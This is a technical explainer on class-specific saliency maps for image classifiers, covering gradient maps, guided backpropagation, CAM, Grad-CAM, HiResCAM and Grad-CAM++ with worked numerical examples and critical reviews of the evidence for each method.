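# Class-specific saliency maps from a network's intermediate layers: gradient methods, their failures, and alternatives without gradients

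## What a class-specific saliency map shows and what it is made from

A class-specific saliency map is a heatmap over an image. It gives each place in the image a number for how much that place mattered to a neural network's score for one chosen class, such as "cat". The same photograph should yield a different map for "dog". Engineers use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on. Computer vision researchers also use them to find objects in photographs when the training images have no boxes marking the objects.

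Class-specific saliency maps are one kind of attribution, which means dividing a network's output among the parts of its input or among its internal activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an image contains many thousands of pixel values and the prediction is a single number, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the prediction among the pixels. Every method therefore relies on its own assumptions about what it means for an input or activation to matter.

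### From pixels to class scores

Most of these networks are convolutional. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a standard example, now called VGG-16 after their Oxford group and the network's sixteen layers of learned weights. Its input is a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The first layer has 64 filters, each a three-by-three-pixel window of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the pixels under the window by the filter's numbers and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, or channel, written A^k for filter number k. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of these maps at once.

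Max pooling between blocks of such layers keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 square, which halves the height and width. VGG-16 pools four times before its last block of convolutions, reducing the grid from 224 cells a side to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer therefore outputs 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells. Neighbouring cells in these maps are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, but through the stacked filters each cell draws on a patch 196 pixels wide.

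These late maps are spatially coarser than early ones, but their channels respond to more meaningful content. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and looked for the image patches that activated each channel most. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and channels in the third to textures such as mesh. Some channels in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole keyboards or to dogs in many poses. Not every late channel responds to an object, though. One in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, whatever was in the foreground.

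After a fifth pooling, VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, where every output is a weighted sum of every input and the grid disappears. The last of them has one output per class, 1,000 in the case of ImageNet. These outputs are the class scores, or logits, and y^c is the score for class c. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p^c = exp(y^c) / Σ_j exp(y^j)

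The sum runs over all classes, so the probability of one class depends on the scores of the others. Suppose a network with only three classes scores "cat" at 3, "dog" at 3 and "car" at 0. The probability of "cat" is 0.49. If the score for "dog" rises to 5, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.12, although its own score is still 3. An optimiser can therefore raise a class's probability just by lowering the other scores. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score to the probability when they generated artificial images typical of a class.

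### Gradients and backpropagation

The gradient of the class score y^c with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each input value. If raising one value by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.02, the slope for that value is 2. A VGG-16 input has 150,528 values, counting each pixel's red, green and blue separately. One could estimate all the slopes by changing one value at a time and rerunning the network each time.

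Backpropagation computes the slope of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. It uses the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes along each route from a pixel to the score. If raising a pixel by 1 raises a cell of a feature map by 0.5, and raising that cell by 1 raises the cat score by 4, the pixel's slope along that route is 2. Its full slope is the sum over all routes. The computation starts at the output, with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other, and works back layer by layer, multiplying by each layer's local slopes. At a ReLU, the local slope is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere. A max-pooling step sends the whole signal back to the position that held the maximum.

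Developers train networks with the same procedure, but in training they compute the slopes of an error with respect to the weights. For a saliency map the weights stay fixed. The backward pass also computes the gradient at every layer it reaches, so it can stop at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and give one slope for each of the 512 × 14 × 14 activations there. All of these slopes measure how sensitive the score is to small changes around one particular image. An input can contribute a great deal to the score even if the score is not very sensitive to it at that point.

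### Maps made at the pixels

The simplest saliency map is the gradient at the image itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman reasoned from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ it behaves approximately like a linear function:

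y^c(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, with w = ∂y^c/∂x taken at x₀

To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the slope in each of the three colour channels at each pixel and kept the largest. The map carries information about where the object is. They turned such maps into boxes, using a colour-segmentation step to help, and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their method had learned only from image labels, and it missed on 46.4% of test images with five guesses allowed. The winner, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes, missed on 29.9%.

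Raw gradient maps are speckled, and two related techniques produce cleaner pictures by changing how the signal passes back through each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, which slightly predates the gradient map, passes back positive signals and drops negative ones, whether or not the unit was active on the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back only if it is positive and the unit was active. Four invented cases show the difference.

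| Value entering the ReLU on the forward pass | Signal from above on the backward pass | Passed on by the gradient | Passed on by deconvolution | Passed on by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient column contains true slopes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves note. The other two columns contain modified slopes, and Wang and colleagues observe that neither can show that a part of the image counted against the class.

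Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made guided-backpropagation maps for the cat and the dog in a single photograph. Both maps show whiskers and fur in fine detail, and they are nearly identical. They then made maps for 90 pairings of an image with one of the two objects in it, and asked 43 online workers which object each map depicted. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than chance, and 53.33% of the time with deconvolution, whose maps are less attractive.

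Gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" look alike mostly because their backward passes differ only in the final-layer weights they start from. Below that layer, both use the same filters and the same pattern of active and inactive units, which the image has already fixed. These shared parts supply the fine detail, so a sharp map doesn't show that the map is specific to the class. Taking absolute values makes the maps even harder to tell apart. The dog's face may lower the cat score, but an absolute-value map shows a strong negative effect as brightly as a strong positive one, so both animals light up whichever one the map is for. Guided backpropagation avoids this particular confusion by discarding negative signals, but that also removes much of what distinguishes one class from another. Its maps hardly change even when random numbers replace the weights of the network's upper layers.

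Intermediate-layer methods address this problem by working at a late convolutional layer, where a channel may respond to dogs' faces and hardly at all to cats. They add up the layer's feature maps with weights that depend on the class; Grad-CAM takes its weights from the gradient. The weights are needed because a channel can be strongly active without mattering to the class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs, the strongest late channel responded to faces, while the score for the correct class depended on the dog. The resulting map is coarse, with 196 cells in place of 50,176 pixels. When Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map, workers named the right object in 61.23% of cases, a clear improvement that still left more than a third of cases without a correct answer.

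### Faithful, well placed or useful

A saliency map can be good in three ways, which people often confuse. It is faithful if it reflects what the network used. It localises well if it covers the labelled object. It is useful if it helps a person do a task better, such as picking the more reliable of two networks.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognised trains by the presence of rails. A faithful map of "train" for this classifier highlights the rails. A map that highlighted the locomotive instead would score well on localisation but misrepresent how the network recognises trains. The faithful map is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to trust the classifier, while the locomotive map is more useful to someone who wants to cut trains out of photographs.

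Training on image labels can lead to this kind of shortcut. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) points out that if nearly every photograph labelled "train" also contains track, the labels don't distinguish the two. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, Kolesnikov and Lampert grouped the image regions that a network's maps picked out, and a person marked whether each group showed the object or something that merely accompanies it. For 182 classes, at least one group showed something other than the object. Removing those groups from the maps raised the share of correct boxes from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles, which usually appear with snow, and from 42% to 80% for speedboats.

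This procedure did not change the network, so if snow was raising the snowmobile score, the corrected map localises better but is less faithful than the one it replaced. *Counterfactual Co-occurring Learning for Bias Mitigation in Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (2023) changes the network instead, pairing the features of one foreground with those of many backgrounds in training so that the prediction stops depending on the background. Where this succeeds, faithfulness and localisation no longer conflict.

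A box can also score well even if it surrounds more than the object. Kolesnikov and Lampert found that a few classes, including bath towels, got worse after their correction, because a box around the whole person wearing the towel often overlaps the true box enough to count as correct.

Boxes alone cannot establish what a network used; someone has to change the image and see how the output changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) with an accurate horse classifier of an older, non-neural type. Their heatmaps, made by dividing the score itself among the pixels, highlighted a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. As the heatmaps suggested, cutting the tag out weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari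 changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap for a neural network trained on the same task highlighted the horse and rider, and consistent with that, the network's output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

Another approach is to plant the shortcut in the training images. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, reports a small experiment in which every training image of a car, and no image of a cat, had a white square in the corner. The resulting classifier scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% without it. On images with the square, the brightest point fell inside it for 96% of input-gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without the square, the brightest point fell in the same area for 56% and 92% of maps, respectively. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, but it is hard to agree fully,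 because that corner contained nothing for the classifier to use. A map that peaks there may reflect a general tendency of the network more than the evidence in the image.

A map's usefulness need not match either of the other two qualities. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers maps from two networks that had both classified an image correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured the more accurate network. The combined Grad-CAM map averaged 1.27 and guided backpropagation averaged 1.00, even though workers could not tell which object the guided backpropagation map was supposed to explain.

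### The usual measures

Two common measures score how well a map locates an object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. Contests usually require an IoU of at least 50%. Two boxes of the same size, for example, have an IoU of 50% when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. The pointing game uses only the brightest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the right class.

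Other measures aim at faithfulness and need no boxes. For the deletion score, a tester removes pixels from most to least important and computes the area under the curve of class probability, which should be small for a good map. The insertion score is the same area when the tester adds pixels in that order to an empty or blurred image, and it should be large. Average drop in confidence is the mean percentage by which the class probability falls when the network receives only the parts of the image that the map highlights, with any rise counted as zero; lower is better. All three use altered images unlike those the network trained on, so the alteration itself may cause part of the change in probability.

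## How CAM and Grad-CAM compute a map

CAM and Grad-CAM both compute a weighted sum of feature maps, and they differ mainly in where the weights come from. CAM takes them from the network's final layer, which is possible only in networks built a certain way. Grad-CAM computes them from the gradient, so it applies to nearly any convolutional network. Many later methods keep the weighted sum and change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods and describes the gradient-based ones as the reference point for most of the research.

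### CAM: a map from the final layer's weights

VGG-16 loses the grid when its fully connected layers mix every cell of every channel. Global average pooling is a much simpler operation that replaces each feature map with its average, one number per channel. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced it to replace fully connected layers, which tend to overfit, meaning that they fit the training images too closely to do well on new ones. Averaging has no weights to learn, so it cannot overfit. The last layer in that design has one feature map per class, and the averages go straight into softmax.

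Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the same pooling also lets a classifier locate objects. Their networks have 1,024 channels in the last convolutional layer, and one linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into class scores. If Z is the number of cells in a feature map, and w_k^c is the learned weight that connects channel k to class c, the network computes

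F^k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c F^k

Zhou and colleagues set the constant term of the linear layer to zero, since it has little or no effect on accuracy. Putting the first line into the second gives a double sum, over channels and over places, and the order of the two sums makes no difference to the result:

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij )

The network itself averages over places first and then adds up the channels. The right-hand side adds up the channels at each place first and then averages over places. The part in brackets is therefore one number per place, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map:

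M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

The class score is exactly the average of this map, so CAM divides the score among the cells of the last convolutional layer. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the 1/Z and get a sum, which only changes the scale.) But each cell draws on a large patch of the photograph, and CAM does not show which pixels in the patch mattered.

Maps for different classes differ because the weights differ. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. The weights can also come from any linear classifier trained later on the pooled averages, since it too has one weight per channel. Zhou and colleagues used such classifiers to make maps for classes the convolutional layers had not been trained on. The map for the action "cleaning the floor", for example, highlights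 the mop.

Average pooling also affects what the network learns. With max pooling, only the strongest cell in each feature map reaches the score, so training does not encourage a channel to respond to more than one distinctive part of an object. With average pooling, each additional part that activates the channel raises the average. When Zhou and colleagues trained one network both ways, its classification accuracy was about the same, but it located objects better with average pooling.

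CAM is limited to networks with a single weight between each channel and each class. VGG-16 has no such weights. Its last feature maps pass through three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between, so a channel's effect on the score depends on where the channel is active and on the other channels' activations. To apply CAM to VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

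The rebuilt VGG network put the wrong class first on 33.4% of validation images, against 31.2% for the original. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and Zhou and colleagues had to add two more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. Arguably, the bigger problem is that someone who wants to know why an existing VGG-16 misclassified a photograph gets an explanation of a different network.

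### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to make the same kind of map without changing or retraining the network.

The user first picks a class c and runs the image through the network. Grad-CAM starts from the score for that class before softmax, y^c, so the map reflects the evidence for the class rather than how it compares with the others. The user can pick a class the network didn't predict, and a common way to investigate an error is to compare the map for the wrong answer with the map for the right one.

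Backpropagation then carries the score's gradient only as far as the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because its channels respond to object parts and other meaningful content, as later layers do, but it still has the spatial grid that fully connected layers lack. The result is a slope ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij for each cell of each channel.

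The third step reduces these slopes to one weight per channel by averaging them over the grid:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

Grad-CAM uses this weight where CAM uses w_k^c. If every cell of channel k rose by the same small amount ε, the score would change by about ε × Z × α_k^c. An even increase across the image in whatever the channel detects would therefore raise the score if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a partial linearisation of the network, because using it approximates everything between the feature maps and the score as a linear function.

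The weights can be informative without any map. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes and used an existing method to label each channel with a concept, such as "book" or "sky". For a photograph classified as a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights included those for books and shelves, while sky, road, water and car were among those with the lowest.

Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and applies a ReLU:

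L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

The feature maps provide the spatial information, and the weights make the map specific to a class. A cell is bright if channels that favour the class are active there and channels that count against it are not. The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, on the reasoning that they probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, Selvaraju and colleagues' error in locating ImageNet objects rose by about 15 percentage points. The ReLU also prevents an ordinary Grad-CAM map from distinguishing a place that counted against the class from one that had no effect.

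For VGG-16, the map at this point has 14 by 14 cells. The last step enlarges it to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 so they can be shown as colours. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, calls this enlarging and rescaling a standard operation in the methods that followed CAM. The enlarged map looks smooth, but it contains no more information than the original 196 cells.

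Rescaling gives the brightest place in a map the value 1, whether the evidence there was strong or weak. Equally bright patches in the "cat" and "dog" maps therefore do not mean that the network found equal evidence for both classes.

The whole procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks that read tissue images, lists among Grad-CAM's practical advantages that it needs little computation and works on existing networks without changes. The review also warns that the maps may highlight background or imaging artefacts.

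### A worked example with two channels

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. A single linear layer without a constant term turns the eight activations into the class score, so the slope of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. The grids below are written row by row, so [[4, 0], [0, 4]] has a 4 at the upper left and another at the lower right.

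| | Feature map | Gradient of the score | Average gradient (weight) | Feature map × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] | [[3, 1], [0, 0]] | 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Channel 2 | [[0, 2], [2, 0]] | [[0, 0], [−2, −2]] | −1 | [[0, −2], [−2, 0]] |

The score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its slope. Only two of the eight products are nonzero: 4 × 3 = 12 at the upper left of channel 1, and 2 × (−2) = −4 at the lower left of channel 2. The score is 12 − 4 = 8.

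For the map, the four slopes of channel 1 add up to 4 and average 1. Those of channel 2 add up to −4 and average −1. Adding the weighted feature maps gives

[[4, −2], [−2, 4]]

and the ReLU turns this into

[[4, 0], [0, 4]]

After rescaling, the upper-left and lower-right cells are 1 and the other two are 0. On a photograph, this map would appear as two equally bright patches in opposite corners. The lower-right patch is bright even though the slopes there are 0 and −2, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient.

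Reversing the sign of both weights gives [[−4, 2], [2, −4]], which becomes [[0, 2], [2, 0]] after the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues call a map made this way a counterfactual explanation. It is meant to highlight regions that lower the class score, so removing them would make the network more confident of the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" should highlight the dog.

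### Where the two methods coincide

If a network already has CAM's architecture, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer yields the same map as CAM. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give a short derivation. The score is

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Raising one cell of channel k by 1 raises that channel's average by 1/Z, and so raises the score by w_k^c/Z. This is true of every cell in the channel:

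∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = w_k^c / Z

The average of Z identical numbers is that same number, so α_k^c = w_k^c/Z. Since Z is the same for all channels, each cell of Grad-CAM's weighted sum equals the corresponding CAM cell divided by Z. Rescaling the values in both maps to run from 0 to 1 removes this difference.

To show this with numbers, suppose the feature maps from the example feed into average pooling and a linear layer with weights 4 and −4, instead of the linear layer used above. CAM gives 4 × A¹ − 4 × A² = [[16, −8], [−8, 16]]. The average of this map is 4, which equals the class score (the pooled averages are 2 and 1, and 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4). The gradient is 1 in every cell of channel 1 and −1 in every cell of channel 2, so Grad-CAM's sum is [[4, −2], [−2, 4]], a quarter of CAM's. The only other difference is the ReLU, which Grad-CAM applies and the original CAM does not.

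Selvaraju and colleagues report measurements that match the algebra. On GoogLeNet, which already ends in average pooling and a linear layer, CAM and Grad-CAM had the same error in locating objects, to two decimal places.

Draelos and Carin list the widely used ResNets and DenseNets as further examples of CAM's architecture. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last layer is a convenient way to compute CAM, so it keeps CAM's exact division of the score. In VGG-16 and any other network with more layers after its last feature maps, the slopes can vary from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM's average replaces them all with one number.

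Cai reaches a similar conclusion from game theory. Cai treats the places in the grid as players who together produce the class score, and seeks each place's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that place joins the others in a random order. Computing this exactly would take far too many runs of the network. But if the network behaves linearly around the image, each place's Shapley value is the sum, over all channels, of its activation times its slope. Grad-CAM uses the same formula with each slope replaced by the channel's average. Just before global average pooling, the slopes within a channel are all equal, so the replacement changes nothing.

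### Captions, answers and other targets

Grad-CAM can start from any output, not just a class score, as long as backpropagation can compute that output's gradient with respect to the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a captioning network, in which a VGG-16 processes the image and a language model writes the sentence. They started from the log probability of the whole caption. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a woman standing nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

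Grad-CAM also applies to visual question answering, where a network receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list of about 1,000. Each answer has a score, so the method works without changes. In one example, the photograph shows a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and the question asks for its colour. The map for "red" highlights the lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlights the cap.

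Examples like this are persuasive, but they are selected. Selvaraju and colleagues made a broader check on 1,374 question-image pairs, comparing the maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the places in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated, was 0.136. That is better than random maps, which score zero, but weak. The correlation also depends on how similarly the network and people work, since a faithful map of a network that works differently from people should not resemble their gaze.

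Later work has applied Grad-CAM to tasks further from classification. In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026), the network outputs a 36 by 36 grid of predicted values rather than a list of classes. To get the single number that Grad-CAM needs, the researchers added up all the values in the grid. The resulting map shows which parts of the input influenced the total, so it would not show which part determined the prediction at one particular point.

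### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the maps are specific to a class, whether they help people choose between networks, and whether they reflect what the network computes.

In the crowd study, Selvaraju and colleagues addressed the first question by asking workers to name the object each map was for. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and the networks were VGG-16 and AlexNet, fine-tuned on the same collection. Workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each of the 360 maps received nine ratings.

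Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the guided-backpropagation picture and the enlarged Grad-CAM map, raised the share of correct answers from 44.44% to 61.23%. Multiplying the deconvolution picture by the Grad-CAM map also raised its share, to 60.37%. Both pictures improved after the same multiplication, which suggests that Grad-CAM added the class information. Still, 61% is only 11 points above guessing, and workers never judged the plain Grad-CAM heatmaps that most people use today.

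In another study, workers rated the reliability of the same two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers varied which network came first. Workers' ratings favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps can help people trust the better network. That may be true, but workers already showed most of this preference with guided backpropagation, whose maps are hardly specific to the class. They may have been responding partly to how clean VGG-16's maps looked. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it cannot rule this out, and a less accurate network with cleaner maps might have misled the same workers.

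To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score falls when each patch of the image is covered in turn. Over 2,510 PASCAL images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. CAM probably scored lower than Grad-CAM because it had to run on a rebuilt network.

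Grad-CAM did better than the alternatives in this comparison, but 0.254 is low for two maps that are supposed to show the same thing. Part of the disagreement may come from occlusion, whose maps depend on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. The result supports the claim that Grad-CAM tracks the network's behaviour better than guided backpropagation does, but not that a single map accurately shows what the network used.

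The Grad-CAM paper also reports that the maps are robust to adversarial noise, meaning tiny changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. After a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat was altered in this way, VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. Those probabilities mean that the airliner score was about 46 higher than the boxer score, and the boxer score itself need not have fallen much. The map shows where the evidence for a class lies, whether or not the network predicts that class.

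Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to examine a VGG-16 classifier they had fine-tuned to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The classifier did well on held-out search results but got only 82% right on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it labelled some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

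They added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%, and the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms. The maps alone could not have established that the classifier relied on gender, because a face might also be highlighted if the classifier relied on something else, such as age or a surgical cap. The maps suggested where to look, and the count, the pattern of errors and the retraining provided the rest of the evidence.

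## Averaging the gradient over space: what it loses and what replaces it

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight and uses it at every position in the grid, but the layers above the feature maps can treat a channel differently at different positions. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, so it could learn that a rippled texture supports "boat" at the bottom of a photograph and is irrelevant at the top. Averaging the gradients over space discards this information. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel enters the Grad-CAM map as a scaled copy of its feature map, with every sign reversed if the weight is negative.

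In the worked example with two channels, Grad-CAM made the upper-left and lower-right cells equally bright, although the upper left added 12 to the class score and the lower right added nothing. It also gave the lower-left and upper-right cells the same value, −2, although the lower left lowered the score by 4 and the upper right had no effect.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, a rule from game theory that a player who never changes the outcome receives nothing. Grad-CAM can break the rule whenever the gradients within a channel differ from place to place, as they commonly do.

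### HiResCAM: multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the channels:

H^c_ij = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij

In the example, channel 1 gives [[12, 0], [0, 0]] and channel 2 gives [[0, 0], [−4, 0]]. Their sum is

[[12, 0], [−4, 0]]

These four numbers add up to 8, the class score. The upper left now has all the positive evidence, the lower left has the negative evidence, and the lower right is zero. As with Grad-CAM, a ReLU and rescaling usually follow, so the final map would show one bright corner. The method needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, because it uses the same gradient.

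The agreement with the score is no accident of the numbers. Draelos and Carin prove that it holds for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Such a network writes its last feature maps out as one long list and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the list plus a constant:

y^c = Σ_k Σ_ij W^c_kij A^k_ij + b^c

Here W^c_kij is the learned weight between class c and one cell of channel k. Raising that cell by 1 raises the score by W^c_kij, so the slope is simply the weight:

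∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = W^c_kij

Putting this into the HiResCAM formula gives

H^c_ij = Σ_k W^c_kij A^k_ij

These are the terms that location (i, j) contributes to the class score. The whole map sums to y^c − b^c, the score without its constant. A positive cell therefore raised the score by its value on the map, and a negative cell lowered it. Because the function is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so it describes large changes as well as small ones.

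The same calculation shows that Grad-CAM averages the weights W^c_kij of each channel into one number. In a network with CAM's architecture, such as a standard ResNet, the weights within each channel are already equal, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer.

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof does not cover it. The networks for which HiResCAM is both provably exact and different from Grad-CAM have a single fully connected layer and no average pooling. This group is fairly narrow, and Draelos and Carin had to build such networks for their own experiments. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing the network to suit the explanation, using either CAM's architecture or HiResCAM with one fully connected layer.

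HiResCAM can mislead when the network has a deeper head, meaning the layers between the feature maps and the score. Suppose a single activation a produces the score a + ReLU(3 − 2a). At a = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the score is 2 and the slope is 1. HiResCAM gives this cell 1 × 2 = 2, which looks like evidence for the class. But setting the activation to 0 raises the score to 3, so the activation was lowering the score, and the slope at a = 2 doesn't reflect that.

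HiResCAM still offers a weaker guarantee for deeper heads. It gives zero to any cell with no connection to the score, because the gradient there is zero whatever the later layers do. Grad-CAM can give such a cell a nonzero value.

### Grad-CAM++: positive slopes and uneven weights

Several other methods change Grad-CAM's average, for different reasons and with different results. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* for photographs with several objects of the same class, and for objects that Grad-CAM highlights only in part.

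Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the problem with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Different parts or views of an object activate 15, 4 and 2 cells of the maps, and the gradient is 1 at every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest patch comes out 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, although each active cell affects the class score equally. They wanted all three patches to be equally bright.

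Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive slopes:

w_k^c = Σ_ij a_ij^kc × ReLU(∂y^c/∂A^k_ij)

The coefficient a_ij^kc is meant to measure how much each cell's slope should count. In the general formula it is a ratio of second and third derivatives. A network built from ReLUs has no useful second derivative, since it is linear between its kinks, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass the class score through an exponential before differentiating. The ratio then simplifies to

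a_ij^kc = 1 / (2 + (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × Σ_ab A^k_ab)

when the slope is not zero. Despite the cell-by-cell coefficients, the result w_k^c is still one number per channel, and Grad-CAM++ still applies it to the whole feature map. It can therefore light up an unused place just as Grad-CAM does.

The derivation of Grad-CAM++ has serious problems. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, note that it starts from one equation per class with an unknown for every cell of every channel, so there are infinitely many solutions. To pick one, it differentiates both sides while treating the unknowns as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. The exponential is also an arbitrary choice, and multiplying the score by a constant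 before exponentiating would change the coefficients.

A bad derivation can still yield a useful formula, so Lerma and Lucas also examined the coefficients. In one VGG-16 example, most of them lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the same concentration around one half appeared across 10,000 further images. This happens because the second term in the denominator is usually small next to the 2. If every coefficient is about one half, the weight is about half the sum of the positive slopes, and rescaling the finished map removes that factor.

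Grad-CAM++ therefore mostly fails to make the correction it was designed for. With constant coefficients, the weights of the three patches in the 80-cell illustration would be in the ratio 15:4:2, the same as in Grad-CAM. The full formula would give more nearly equal weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, but only because the invented activations and slopes are large.

Only the decision to drop negative slopes remains. Lerma and Lucas tested this on 4,219 photographs that VGG-16 classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They dimmed each photograph according to its map and compared the probabilities that the network then gave the right class. On average, the probability was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with a simple version of Grad-CAM that averages only positive slopes. When they computed the maps from probabilities instead of scores, the ratios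 were 1.27 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.25 for the simple version. They also found that some published code labelled "Grad-CAM" already drops negative slopes, so two people who report using Grad-CAM may have run different methods.

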